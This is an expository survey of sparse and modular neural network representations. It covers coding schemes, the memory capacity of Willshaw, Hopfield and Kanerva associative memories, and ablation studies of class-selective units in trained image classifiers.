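# Sparse and modular representations in neural networks: class-specific memory, forgetting and interpretability

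## Local, sparse and distributed codes

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple elements called units. What it learns about cats may be spread over nearly all of its units, confined to a handful of them (a sparse representation), or held in one identifiable group (a modular representation). Researchers pursue sparse and modular networks partly to save computation. They also hope that these networks will forget less of their old material when they learn something new, and that people can more easily understand how they work.

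### Units, layers and training

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation for that input. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so a ReLU unit's activation is always zero or positive. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) writes a three-layer network as f(x) = σ(w₃σ(w₂σ(w₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃), where each w is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases and σ is the simple function. In a convolutional network, which is common in image recognition, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The filter counts as one unit,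 however many positions it covers.

Training aims to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average over the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent takes an example or a small batch, computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for a weight leading out of a unit is proportional to the unit's activation. This matters a great deal for sparse networks, because if a unit is silent for some input, a plain gradient step on that input doesn't change the unit's outgoing weights. With ReLU, the incoming weights don't change either, because the function is flat wherever the unit's summed input is negative.

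Many experiments use classification, in which the network assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To find out what a unit contributes, researchers ablate it, which means removing it or fixing its activation, and measure how much worse the network performs. Ablation tests for a causal effect, whereas a list of the inputs that excite the unit shows only a correlation. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reason that ablating the only unit that detects dogs should make the network worse at recognising dogs. They add that the result can depend on which other units the experimenter disturbs at the same time.

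Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and updates these vectors in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant the other available tokens are and mixes in their contents in that proportion. The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual modern form of the feed-forward layer as W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x)). The weight matrices W_u and W_g each turn the vector x into a new vector, typically a longer one. The layer applies the function σ to W_g x and multiplies the result by W_u x, entry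 by entry. W_d then brings the product back to the original size. People usually call the entries of this intermediate product the transformer's units, or neurons.

### What eight units can represent

A code is the rule that assigns each item a pattern of activation. A layer of eight units, each either on or off, can represent 8 items if exactly one unit must be on. If exactly two must be on, it can represent 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. If any pattern is allowed, including all units off, it can represent 2⁸ = 256, with an average of four units on per pattern.

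| Rule | Available codes | Codes in which a given unit takes part | Units that two different codes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit on (local) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Two units on (a small stand-in for sparse) | 28 | 7 | 0 or 1 |
| Any pattern (distributed) | 256 | 128 | about 2 on average |

Two active units in eight is not very sparse for a real network. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, gives the example of 10 neurons out of 10,000 encoding a picture of a lion. A layer of that size has about 2.7 × 10³³ possible patterns of ten active units, and two patterns chosen at random share no units about 99% of the time.

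Usage varies somewhat. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls a code dense when about half the units are on for an average item. He needs no category for codes with more than half on, because swapping on and off turns such a code into an equivalent one with fewer than half on. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a code distributed when each item uses many units and each unit serves many items, which would include most sparse codes. "Distributed" contrasts with "sparse" only in a narrower sense, in which every item uses a large share of the units.

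The local code is the easiest to read. Hinton and colleagues say that the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge, but they warn that someone who wires up such a network by hand may only think they understand it if its behavior really comes from many units influencing one another. A local code can also show several items at once without confusion. Even the two-unit code can cause confusion here. If one item uses units 1 and 2 and another uses units 3 and 4, showing both activates four units. Those four units contain six possible pairs, four of which represent items that are not there. Földiák calls these false items ghosts, and in a dense code they limit the layer to one item at a time.

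A local code is clear, but it can represent only a small number of items, and losing a unit means losing an item. Duplicating units easily fixes the second problem. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, still count a code as local if several units represent each item, provided that no two items share a unit. Földiák calculates that if a unit works 99% of the time and copies fail independently, at least one of two copies will work 99.99% of the time.

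More seriously, nothing learned about one item in a local code carries over to another. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a distributed code, training changes the weights leading out of all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too, without any further training. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the link from the units that all apes share, and the association with onions ends up on the units that distinguish chimpanzees. With one unit per species, none of this happens unless the designer adds a mechanism for it.

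The same spillover is harmful when the items are unrelated. Training on one input then changes the output for another, which is called interference. Hinton and colleagues point out that patterns with no overlap would prevent interference but would also eliminate the automatic generalisation. I don't expect any code to avoid this trade-off, because the network has no information in advance about which spillover will be useful.

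Sparse codes fall between local and fully distributed codes. What is learned about one pattern generalises to patterns that share a few of its active units without interfering with those that share none, and the code can still represent many patterns. Földiák rates sparse codes as good at generalisation, fast to learn and only moderately prone to interference, with a larger memory capacity than either extreme. His ratings are qualitative and rest on arguments about on/off units and simple learning rules, made with the brain in mind. They give reasons to try sparse codes in trained networks but do not establish how those networks behave.

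Sparsity also does not determine what the units stand for. In the two-unit code, each unit is active for seven items. If the designer assigns the codes at random, the seven items that activate unit 1 might be a teapot, a lawsuit, the colour green and four other unrelated things. If the codes follow the items' features, all seven might have stripes. Földiák points out that both schemes can be equally sparse, but only the second lets an observer tell from the codes how two items are alike. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One proposed explanation for such units in trained networks is superposition, the storage of more features than there are units.

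### Few active units, or rarely active units

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of sparseness. Population sparseness describes how few units one input activates, and lifetime sparseness describes how few inputs activate one unit. In a table with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and a mark wherever an input activates a unit, population sparseness means few marks per row and lifetime sparseness means few marks per column.

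Suppose first that unit 1 is on for all eight inputs and the other seven units are always off. Each input activates only one unit, so the code is as sparse as possible for each input, but it is useless because all eight inputs produce the same response. Now suppose that all eight units are on for input 1 and off for the rest. Each unit is rarely active, but input 1 activates the whole layer. In both codes, units are active in 8 of the 64 unit-input pairs, the same as in a local code that gives each input its own unit, so the average share of active units does not distinguish the three codes.

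Vinje and Gallant's sparseness measure also works for graded activations. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies it to model units, both across units for one input and across inputs for one unit: s = (1 − (Σr)² / (N Σr²)) / (1 − 1/N), where the r are the N activations. It runs from 0, when all N are equally active, to 1, when only one is active. For eight on/off units, s is 0.86 with two on and 0.57 with four on. In the table where unit 1 is always on, s across units is 1 for every input, and s across inputs is 0 for unit 1. Neither use of s measures whether a unit prefers one class to the others, so that needs a separate measure.

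### Activation, weight and routing sparsity

Activation sparsity means that only a few units are active for any one input, and different inputs may activate different units. Weight sparsity means that most connection weights are zero, whatever the input. A convolutional layer has some weight sparsity by design, because each output connects to only a small patch of the image. Routing sparsity means that each input passes through only some of the network's modules, which are groups of units treated as single parts.

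The mixture of experts is the standard example of routing. It replaces one feed-forward layer with a router and n smaller networks, called experts. The router computes a score for every expert from the token's vector, keeps the k highest scores, and converts them into proportions that add up to one (*EvoESAP*, 2026). The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by these proportions. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the other two are not used for that token.

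A layer with four inputs and four ReLU units is enough to pull these properties apart:

- Connect each unit to one input only, with weight 1. Twelve of the sixteen weights are zero, yet an input of four positive numbers activates all four units. The layer has weight sparsity and no activation sparsity.
- Connect each unit to its own input with weight 1 and to the other three with weight −1. No weight is zero. A unit now comes on only if its own input exceeds the sum of the others, and for non-negative inputs at most one unit can manage that. The layer has activation sparsity and no weight sparsity.
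- Build two experts of four units each, make every weight positive, and let a router pick one expert per input. For positive inputs, all the weights and all the units of the chosen expert are in use. The only sparsity comes from routing, though someone who counted over both experts would find half the units idle.

Real models combine different kinds of sparsity. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) found that about 55% of the activation outputs in one expert of the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B were within 0.003 of zero. Activations were therefore sparse even inside an expert that the router had already selected. This result covers a single expert in a single layer, and others may differ.

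Measuring sparsity requires a rule for which activations count as near zero, because the smooth functions that most current language models use in place of ReLU seldom output exactly zero. Szatkowski and colleagues keep the largest activations until they account for a chosen fraction of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. With activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and a fraction of 80%, the rule keeps the 5 and the 3, which gives a sparsity of 60%. They then measure the highest sparsity at which a model retains at least 99% of its original performance. This level tended to rise with model size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested. Models can therefore tolerate sparse activations without being designed for them.

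### The claims about forgetting and interpretability

Continual learning is learning from data that arrive in sequence, without full access to the earlier data. Networks trained this way are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of what they learned before. How severe the forgetting appears depends on the test. Suppose a network learns to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. In the task-incremental setting, the tester tells the network which pair a digit belongs to, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In the class-incremental setting, the network must choose among all the digits seen so far, and by the end guessing is right 10% of the time. This setting is much harder because the network must also compare digits that it never saw together in training.

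Many of the proposed remedies borrow from neuroscience. *Engram Memory Encoding and Retrieval* (Szelogowski, 2025) reviews work on engrams, sparse sets of neurons that undergo lasting changes when an animal learns and become active again when it remembers. Engrams are a source of designs for artificial networks, but their role in animal memory doesn't show that those designs work.

Training on new material should cause less forgetting of old material if the two use different units, weights or modules. Bricken makes a version of this claim for activation sparsity, which he says lets a network form specialised memory modules that later learning overwrites less often.

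Sparse networks are said to be easier to interpret because fewer parts take part in each computation. The argument differs for each kind of sparsity. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) argues that activation sparsity inside the experts helps to disentangle features, making each unit more likely to represent one thing. Räuker and colleagues argue that weight sparsity makes the relations between units simpler to analyse because there are fewer connections, and that modules could let a person study a network one part at a time.

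## Why a sparse code can store more memories

Földiák's claim that sparse codes have a larger memory capacity than local or dense ones is easiest to check in an associative memory. This type of network stores patterns of activity and reproduces a whole pattern when cued with part of it or with a partner pattern. A few lines of arithmetic give the capacity of the simplest such network.

### The Willshaw network

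David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described this network in 1969. Its units and the connections between them are each either on or off. All connections are off at first. To store a pattern, the network switches on every connection between two units that are active in that pattern, and connections that are already on stay on. To recall a pattern, the user activates the cue units. Each unit in the layer then adds up its switched-on connections from the cue units, and turns on if the total equals the number of cue units.

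Every unit that belongs to the stored pattern passes this test, because storing the pattern switched on all the connections it needs. The only possible errors are extra units turning on. For example, if a network has stored the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, and the cue is units 1 and 2, unit 3 also turns on because the other two pairs connected it to units 1 and 2.

*Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory* (Sacouto and Wichert, 2023) gives the standard calculation for random patterns. If each pattern activates M of N units, then after L patterns the share of connections that are on is p = 1 − (1 − M²/N²)^L. A unit outside the pattern turns on only if all M of its connections to the cue are on, which has a probability of about p^M. The expected number of false units is therefore about (N − M)p^M.

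A layer of 1,000 units has a million connections, counting those from a unit to itself. A pattern with 10 active units uses 100 of them, and half the connections are on after about 6,900 patterns. Recall from a full cue then activates about one false unit (990 × 0.5¹⁰). A pattern with 100 active units uses 10,000 connections, so half are on after only 69 patterns.

The ratio of 100 to 1 overstates the gain in two ways. A pattern of 10 units out of 1,000 carries about 78 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible patterns), and a pattern of 100 units carries about 464. The denser network also isn't full after 69 patterns, because a false unit would need 100 live connections and the chance of that is negligible. If it may go on storing until it too makes about one false unit per recall, it reaches about 210 patterns. (The simple formula gives 270, but it ignores the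 fact that a unit belonging to many patterns has more live connections than the average unit, which matters at this density.)

| Active units per pattern | Patterns stored | Connections on | False units per recall | Bits per pattern | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,700 | 10% | about 1 | 27 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 6,900 | 50% | about 1 | 78 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 69 | 50% | practically 0 | 464 | 0.03 |
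| 100 | 210 | 88% | about 1 | 464 | 0.10 |

At equal accuracy, the code with 10 active units stores about 33 times as many patterns as the code with 100, but only five or six times as much information. The sparser code stores more of both because the number of connections a pattern uses grows with the square of its number of active units, while the pattern's information grows more slowly. With 3 active units the network holds even more patterns, but each carries so little information that the total falls. The total is highest when the number of active units is close to log₂ N, which is 10 for a layer of 1,000.

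These figures assume a full cue. If the cue contains only 5 of the 10 units, the threshold drops to 5, and a network with half its connections on returns 990 × 0.5⁵, or about 31, false units. To keep the number of false units near one, the network can store only about 2,900 patterns. Overfilling the network produces far more false units. After 69,000 patterns, ten times the number that fills half the connections, 99.9% of the connections are on, so any cue activates nearly the whole layer.

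### Capacity in bits per connection

Sacouto and Wichert, who build on Günther Palm's work with this memory, give its best capacity as ln 2, or 0.69 bits per connection. This is a limit for very large networks, and it is based on M log₂ N bits for a pattern of M active units. In the example above, that formula gives about 100 bits instead of 78, which accounts for the difference between 0.69 and 0.54.

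The result also depends on what counts as successful storage. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) also obtain 0.69 bits when they require the network to reproduce a given pattern exactly, with a probability that approaches one as the network grows. If the network must reproduce every stored pattern exactly, and all patterns have the same number of active units, the capacity falls to 0.23. Under the same requirement, the best possible choice of on/off connections could reach about 0.45. The Willshaw rule, a simple local operation, therefore achieves about half of the possible capacity.

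For comparison, the Hopfield network (1982) stores patterns in which about half the units are in one state and half in the other, and its connections take graded values. Dubreuil and colleagues put its capacity at about 0.14 bits per connection. According to *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987), a network of n units can store n/(2 log n) patterns, or roughly 72 for 1,000 units, and recover most of them exactly. It can store half as many if it must recover all of them exactly.

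Amari (1989), in *Characteristics of Sparsely Encoded Associative Memory*, analysed networks with graded connections that store patterns whose components are mostly zero. Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, compare a model of Amari's type with the Willshaw network. In the Amari-type model, a connection's weight is the number of patterns that use both its units, while in the Willshaw network it is 1 if any pattern uses both and 0 otherwise. With about log N active units per pattern, both can store on the order of N²/(log N)² patterns, whereas the Hopfield network's limit grows at most in proportion to N. Löwe and Vermet also let one connection join n units instead of two. This raises the order to Nⁿ/(log N)ⁿ, but the number of possible connections also grows, as Nⁿ. They prove that any one stored pattern is stable, but not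 that all patterns are stable at once or that the network can repair a damaged cue.

Real networks fall well short of these limits, particularly if they must keep learning. The Willshaw rule can only switch connections on, so continued storage eventually destroys every memory. Dubreuil and colleagues studied a rule that can also switch a connection off when only one of its two units is active. New patterns then gradually replace old ones, but the capacity is only 0.083 bits per connection, about a ninth of the Willshaw figure. For a network of 10,000 units that is shown each pattern once, they calculated a capacity of 7,800 patterns, compared with the 70,000 predicted by the formula for large networks. Giving every pattern the same number of active units roughly doubled the capacity.

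### When sparseness does not raise capacity

The advantage depends on the kind of unit and on the learning rule. *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks* (Rolls and Treves, 1990) starts with linear units, whose output is proportional to their input. Under a Hebb rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active, the response to a cue is the sum of all the stored outputs, each weighted by the overlap between its input pattern and the cue. Activations cannot be negative, so the outputs stored for other patterns drop out of the sum only if no two input patterns share an active unit. If each pattern activates a fraction a of the units, at most 1/a patterns can meet this condition, which is 100 patterns for a = 0.01 and 10 for a = 0.1.

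For linear units, sparse codes lose their advantage under a slightly different rule, in which the connections change in proportion to the input activity minus its average. For example, the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) share one active unit. Subtracting the average of 0.5 from the second gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The products of its entries with those of the first pattern add up to zero, so the patterns do not interfere despite their overlap. With N inputs, the network can keep up to N such patterns apart, and Rolls and Treves find no special benefit from making them sparse.

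Units with a threshold behave differently because they can ignore interference that stays below it. Rolls and Treves estimate the signal from the right pattern and the noise from the others, and find that sparseness raises the number of distinguishable patterns under every rule they consider. With the plain Hebb rule, the number can grow as 1/a². With the subtracting rule, it grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and can greatly exceed that number if both input and output patterns are sparse. For the Willshaw network, they give a limit on the order of 1/a², which is 10,000 for a = 0.01 and agrees well with the 6,900 calculated above. They caution that total information may depend on sparseness quite differently from the number of patterns, as it does in the table.

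### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

The Willshaw network needs patterns that are already sparse, whereas sparse distributed memory accepts dense patterns and converts them to a sparse code. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes sparse distributed memory as a generalisation of ordinary computer memory.

In an ordinary computer memory, each address picks out one storage location. Kanerva's example uses addresses of 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these, far too many to build a location for each, so the memory has only a million locations, with addresses chosen at random. An incoming address x almost never matches one of them exactly, so it activates every location whose address differs from x in at most H bits, where H is the activation radius. Two random 1,000-bit addresses differ in about 500 bits, with a standard deviation of about 16, so even a radius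 of 446 selects only about 350 of the million locations.

Each location holds one counter for every bit of the words to be stored. Let aₘ be the address of location m and cₘ its list of counters, all zero at first. To write a word w at address x, the memory replaces every 0 in w by −1, giving w′, and applies

cₘ ← cₘ + w′ for every m whose address aₘ is within H bits of x.

To read at address x, it adds up the counters of the active locations,

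s = Σ cₘ over every m whose address aₘ is within H bits of x,

and returns a 1 for each positive entry of s and a 0 for the rest. Each bit of the output is thus a majority vote among everything written to the active locations.

If w was written at address x, reading at x retrieves it because the same 350 locations are active and each contains a copy of w. An unrelated address shares an average of only about 0.12 active locations with x, so other words contribute a few stray copies whose bits tend to cancel out. The active locations form a very sparse code for a dense address, and the small overlap between these codes limits interference between the stored words.

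Keeler, in *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, calculates how quickly the noise builds up. Let m be the number of locations, δ the fraction that an address activates and T the number of stored words. For random data, his formula for the ratio R of signal to noise is approximately

R² = m / (1/δ + T + Tmδ²).

The term 1/δ comes from variation in the number of active locations, T from single stray copies, and Tmδ² from the chance that the same unrelated word appears in several active locations. A small radius makes 1/δ large and a wide radius makes Tmδ² large, so the best fraction of active locations is an intermediate one, δ = (2Tm)^(−1/3). For 10,000 words and a million locations, that is about 370 active locations, close to what a radius of 446 gives.

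With this radius and 10,000 stored words, R is about 8.4 and errors are extremely rare. With 100,000 words, about 2 of the 1,000 output bits are wrong, and with a million words about 170 are wrong. The memory fails sooner when the cue is damaged, because an address with 100 wrong bits reaches only about 80 of the 350 locations that hold the word. With 10,000 words stored, the output then has about 20 wrong bits, and if the word was written at its own address, reading again from that output removes nearly all of them. With 100,000 words stored, the output has about 250 wrong bits, more than the cue itself, so the memory can no longer correct a damaged cue even though it still works with an exact address.

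Chou (1987) shows that the capacity of sparse distributed memory can grow exponentially with the length of the address if the memory's parameters are optimal. It can store more patterns because it can add locations without lengthening the words, but Keeler finds that total information remains proportional to the number of connections, with the same constant as in Hopfield's network. If each connection is limited to a single bit, Keeler puts both designs at about 0.07 bits per connection, far below Willshaw's 0.69.

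### From stored words to classes, layers and attention

The stored word does not have to resemble its address. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* that the memory can store a pattern's class label instead of the pattern itself. For ten classes, each location needs ten counters, and a training image of class 3 adds one to the third counter of every location it activates. To classify a new image, the memory sums each class's counter over the locations the image activates and predicts the class with the largest total.

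This is equivalent to a weighted vote among the training examples. Each example adds one vote to its class for every location it shares with the new input. In the million-location memory, an example 100 bits away contributes about 80 votes, one 250 bits away about 13, and an unrelated one 0.12. The memory doesn't have to compare the input with each example, because writing has already added the examples together in the counters.

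The read operation has nearly the same form as a network with one hidden layer. Suppose that addresses consist of +1s and −1s instead of 1s and 0s. Multiplying two N-bit addresses entry by entry and adding the results gives N minus twice the number of bits in which they differ. A location is therefore active exactly when this sum, taken between its address and the input, is at least N − 2H, or 108 in the example. This makes the location an ordinary threshold unit, with its address as incoming weights and its counters as outgoing weights. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, with ξ for the input, the two operations are

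- memory: y = Xᵥ b(Xₐᵀξ)
- network: y = Xᵥ f(Xₐᵀξ + bₐ) + bᵥ

where Xₐ contains the addresses or incoming weights, Xᵥ the counters or outgoing weights, b is an on/off threshold, f is a function such as ReLU, and bₐ and bᵥ are biases. The two differ mainly in how they learn. Kanerva's addresses are random and fixed, and each example changes the counters once, by addition. Gradient descent changes both sets of weights repeatedly. A resemblance between the formulas does not make an ordinary trained layer a sparse memory, since its units may all be active together. Bricken and colleagues had to add a rule that keeps only the k most active units, among other changes, to turn the memory into a trainable network for continual learning.

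The weighted vote links the memory to transformer attention, which also returns a weighted sum of stored vectors. An attention layer compares a query vector with a key vector for each available token, takes the exponential of each similarity score, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. Reading from the memory approximates this if all queries and keys have the same length, so that their product measures only how close they are, if the number of shared locations falls roughly exponentially as two addresses move apart, and if the output is divided by the total number of votes. The million-location memory meets the exponential condition only loosely, as the number of shared locations falls by a factor of between about 3 and 10 for each additional 100 bits, up to a distance of 500. Bricken and colleagues also relate the memory to modern Hopfield networks, which have much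 larger capacities, provided that these update only once instead of repeating until they settle. Löwe and Vermet mention a close relation between attention and a continuous Hopfield model with exponential capacity.

### Patterns that resemble each other

All the capacity figures so far assume random patterns, but members of one class usually resemble each other. Suppose that a Willshaw network of 1,000 units stores 50 classes, that each class has its own 20 units, and that each member activates a random 10 of those 20. With 10 members per class, the network stores 500 patterns. Even though fewer than 2% of its connections are on, recalling one member wrongly activates about 5 of the other 10 units in its class. With 20 members per class, it activates nearly all of them, so the output identifies the class but not the member.

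Dubreuil and colleagues measured a related loss of capacity in networks trained on noisy versions of a set of prototypes instead of on the prototypes themselves. When the noisy patterns shared 80% of their active units with the prototype, capacity fell from 0.69 to 0.12 bits per connection. The networks stored less information but generalised from the noisy patterns to their common prototype, which they might never have seen in clean form.

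The same blending can be useful. Kanerva stored nine noisy versions of a circle, each with about 20% noise, in a memory for 256-bit words. When he cued the memory with a tenth noisy version, it returned a much cleaner circle, and a second read returned a nearly perfect one. The blending therefore helps the memory recognise circles but prevents it from recovering any one of the nine stored versions.

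Blending does more damage when similar inputs need different outputs. In the million-location memory, two addresses 100 bits apart share about 80 of their 350 active locations. If inputs all lie that close together and each stores an unrelated word, about 20 of them make the noise as strong as the signal, compared with hundreds of thousands of random inputs. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues say that a memory with fixed random addresses cannot model real-world data effectively. Keeler proposes drawing the location addresses from the same distribution as the data and adjusting the radius for each input so that the number of active locations stays constant. His capacity formula then applies again, provided that the distribution is smooth and not too dense and that the outputs are still random. Class labels don't meet the last condition because many inputs share one output, but this sharing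 also makes blending harmless.

Another solution is to give the memory better codes. Sacouto and Wichert examined two standard sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and found that the images are not sparse and that some pixels are active more often than others. Equal use matters because a sparse code that activated the same few units for every image would make all the patterns compete for the same connections. They built an encoder from separate groups of units. Each group receives one randomly chosen region of the image, and only the unit that best fits the region turns on. A penalty on units that turn on too often evens out their use. Similar images still share active units in regions where they look alike, but can activate different units in other regions.

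With 1,024 units, the memory still had a high share of correct units in its output when it stored roughly 8,000 image codes, about eight times its number of units, while codes from a classical sparse-coding method deteriorated quickly. This is fairly close to the theoretical limit of about 11,400 for random patterns with 8 active units. The encoder's codes also performed nearly as well as random ones when the memory had to produce one image's code from another's, although slightly uneven use of the units caused false activations once the memory was very full. Codes for real images from a few classes can therefore approach the theoretical capacity, but only if they preserve enough of the differences between the images.

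## When a unit can be said to represent a class

In an associative memory, the designer or the encoder decides which units each pattern uses. Nobody makes that decision in an ordinary trained network, so researchers have to find out by experiment what its units do. If they say that a unit represents cats, they may mean any of three things:

- The unit responds mainly to cats.
- The network needs the unit in order to recognise cats.
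- The unit's activation is enough, on its own, to tell whether an image shows a cat.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. If two identical units are both active for every cat and nothing else, either one is enough to identify cats, but the network can lose one of them without harm. If three on/off units label eight classes in binary, each unit is on for four classes. No single unit identifies a class, but removing one leaves four pairs of classes that the network can't tell apart. A unit may also respond only to cats but have outgoing weights of zero, so the network doesn't use it.

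### Measuring how a unit responds

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure of response from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class and compute

selectivity = (largest class mean − mean of the rest) / (largest class mean + mean of the rest).

For activations that are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit responds equally to all classes, to 1, when it responds to only one.

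Very different units can have the same score. With ten classes, a unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for each of the others scores 0.8. A unit that averages 1 for two classes and 0 for the other eight also scores 0.8, because the mean of the rest is 1/9. The problem grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to 100 of them and to nothing else scores 0.82. Averaging also hides differences within a class. A unit that is active for only one cat picture in a hundred, and for nothing else, still has a perfect score of 1.

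Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, add a third measure, Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity. It compares the distribution of a unit's activations for one class with the distribution over all inputs, and takes the class for which the two differ most. For on/off units and ten equally common classes, the measures give these values:

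| Unit is on for | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one class | 1.00 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| two classes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| all classes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The unit that is on for five classes carries the most information about class overall but does little to identify any particular class. All three measures describe how the unit responds, but none shows whether the rest of the network depends on it.

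### Removing units from trained networks

Morcos and colleagues tested for dependence by ablating single units and measuring how much the loss on test images rose. They used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. Highly selective units were also no more important than unselective ones in the ImageNet network.

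Their other experiments suggested that good networks rely less on single units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's summed input across a batch of examples, lowered selectivity but raised mutual information. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through the images that most excite its units might mislead researchers. But they tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as wheels or stripes.

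In reply, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. They tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Averaged over 365 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

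Looking only at the worst-hit class somewhat exaggerates a unit's importance, because the worst of 365 noisy changes in accuracy will nearly always look like a loss. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random and removed one of the new directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing a single unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a mixture did, which indicates that class information tends to line up with individual units. They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect.

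Ablating a unit often does the most harm to a class other than the one its response would suggest. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for every class. It was right for only 38% of the units in networks it had not seen, though this is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the correlation between selectivity and the loss for the worst-hit class as significant but relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. A unit's selectivity is therefore a reason to test it by ablation, but it can't replace the test.

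Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the conflicting results, namely whether units are ranked across the whole network or within each layer. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 networks per setting, and removed increasing numbers of units in order of their scores. If a measure reflects importance, removing the lowest-scoring units should do little damage. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. But when they ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLU units, the more informative and more selective units were more important.

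Amjad and colleagues attribute the difference to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 2 and 4 points. Within each layer the more selective unit is more important, yet the rank correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy across all four units is −0.6. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth and that ablations in early layers do more damage, so the paradox probably contributes to their result. It can't fully explain that result, because they also found a negative correlation within early layers.

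Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, removed units one at a time from two late layers of AlexNet and of VGG-19, both convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Each layer had 4,096 units. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss when it was removed was −0.43 in the earlier AlexNet layer and −0.09 in the later one. In VGG-19 it was −0.32 and −0.10. Removing some of the selective units lowered the loss. This was true of 597 units with above-median selectivity in the earlier AlexNet layer. Removing them typically raised the loss for the category they preferred and lowered it for the others, so these units helped the network with one category but hurt it on the rest.

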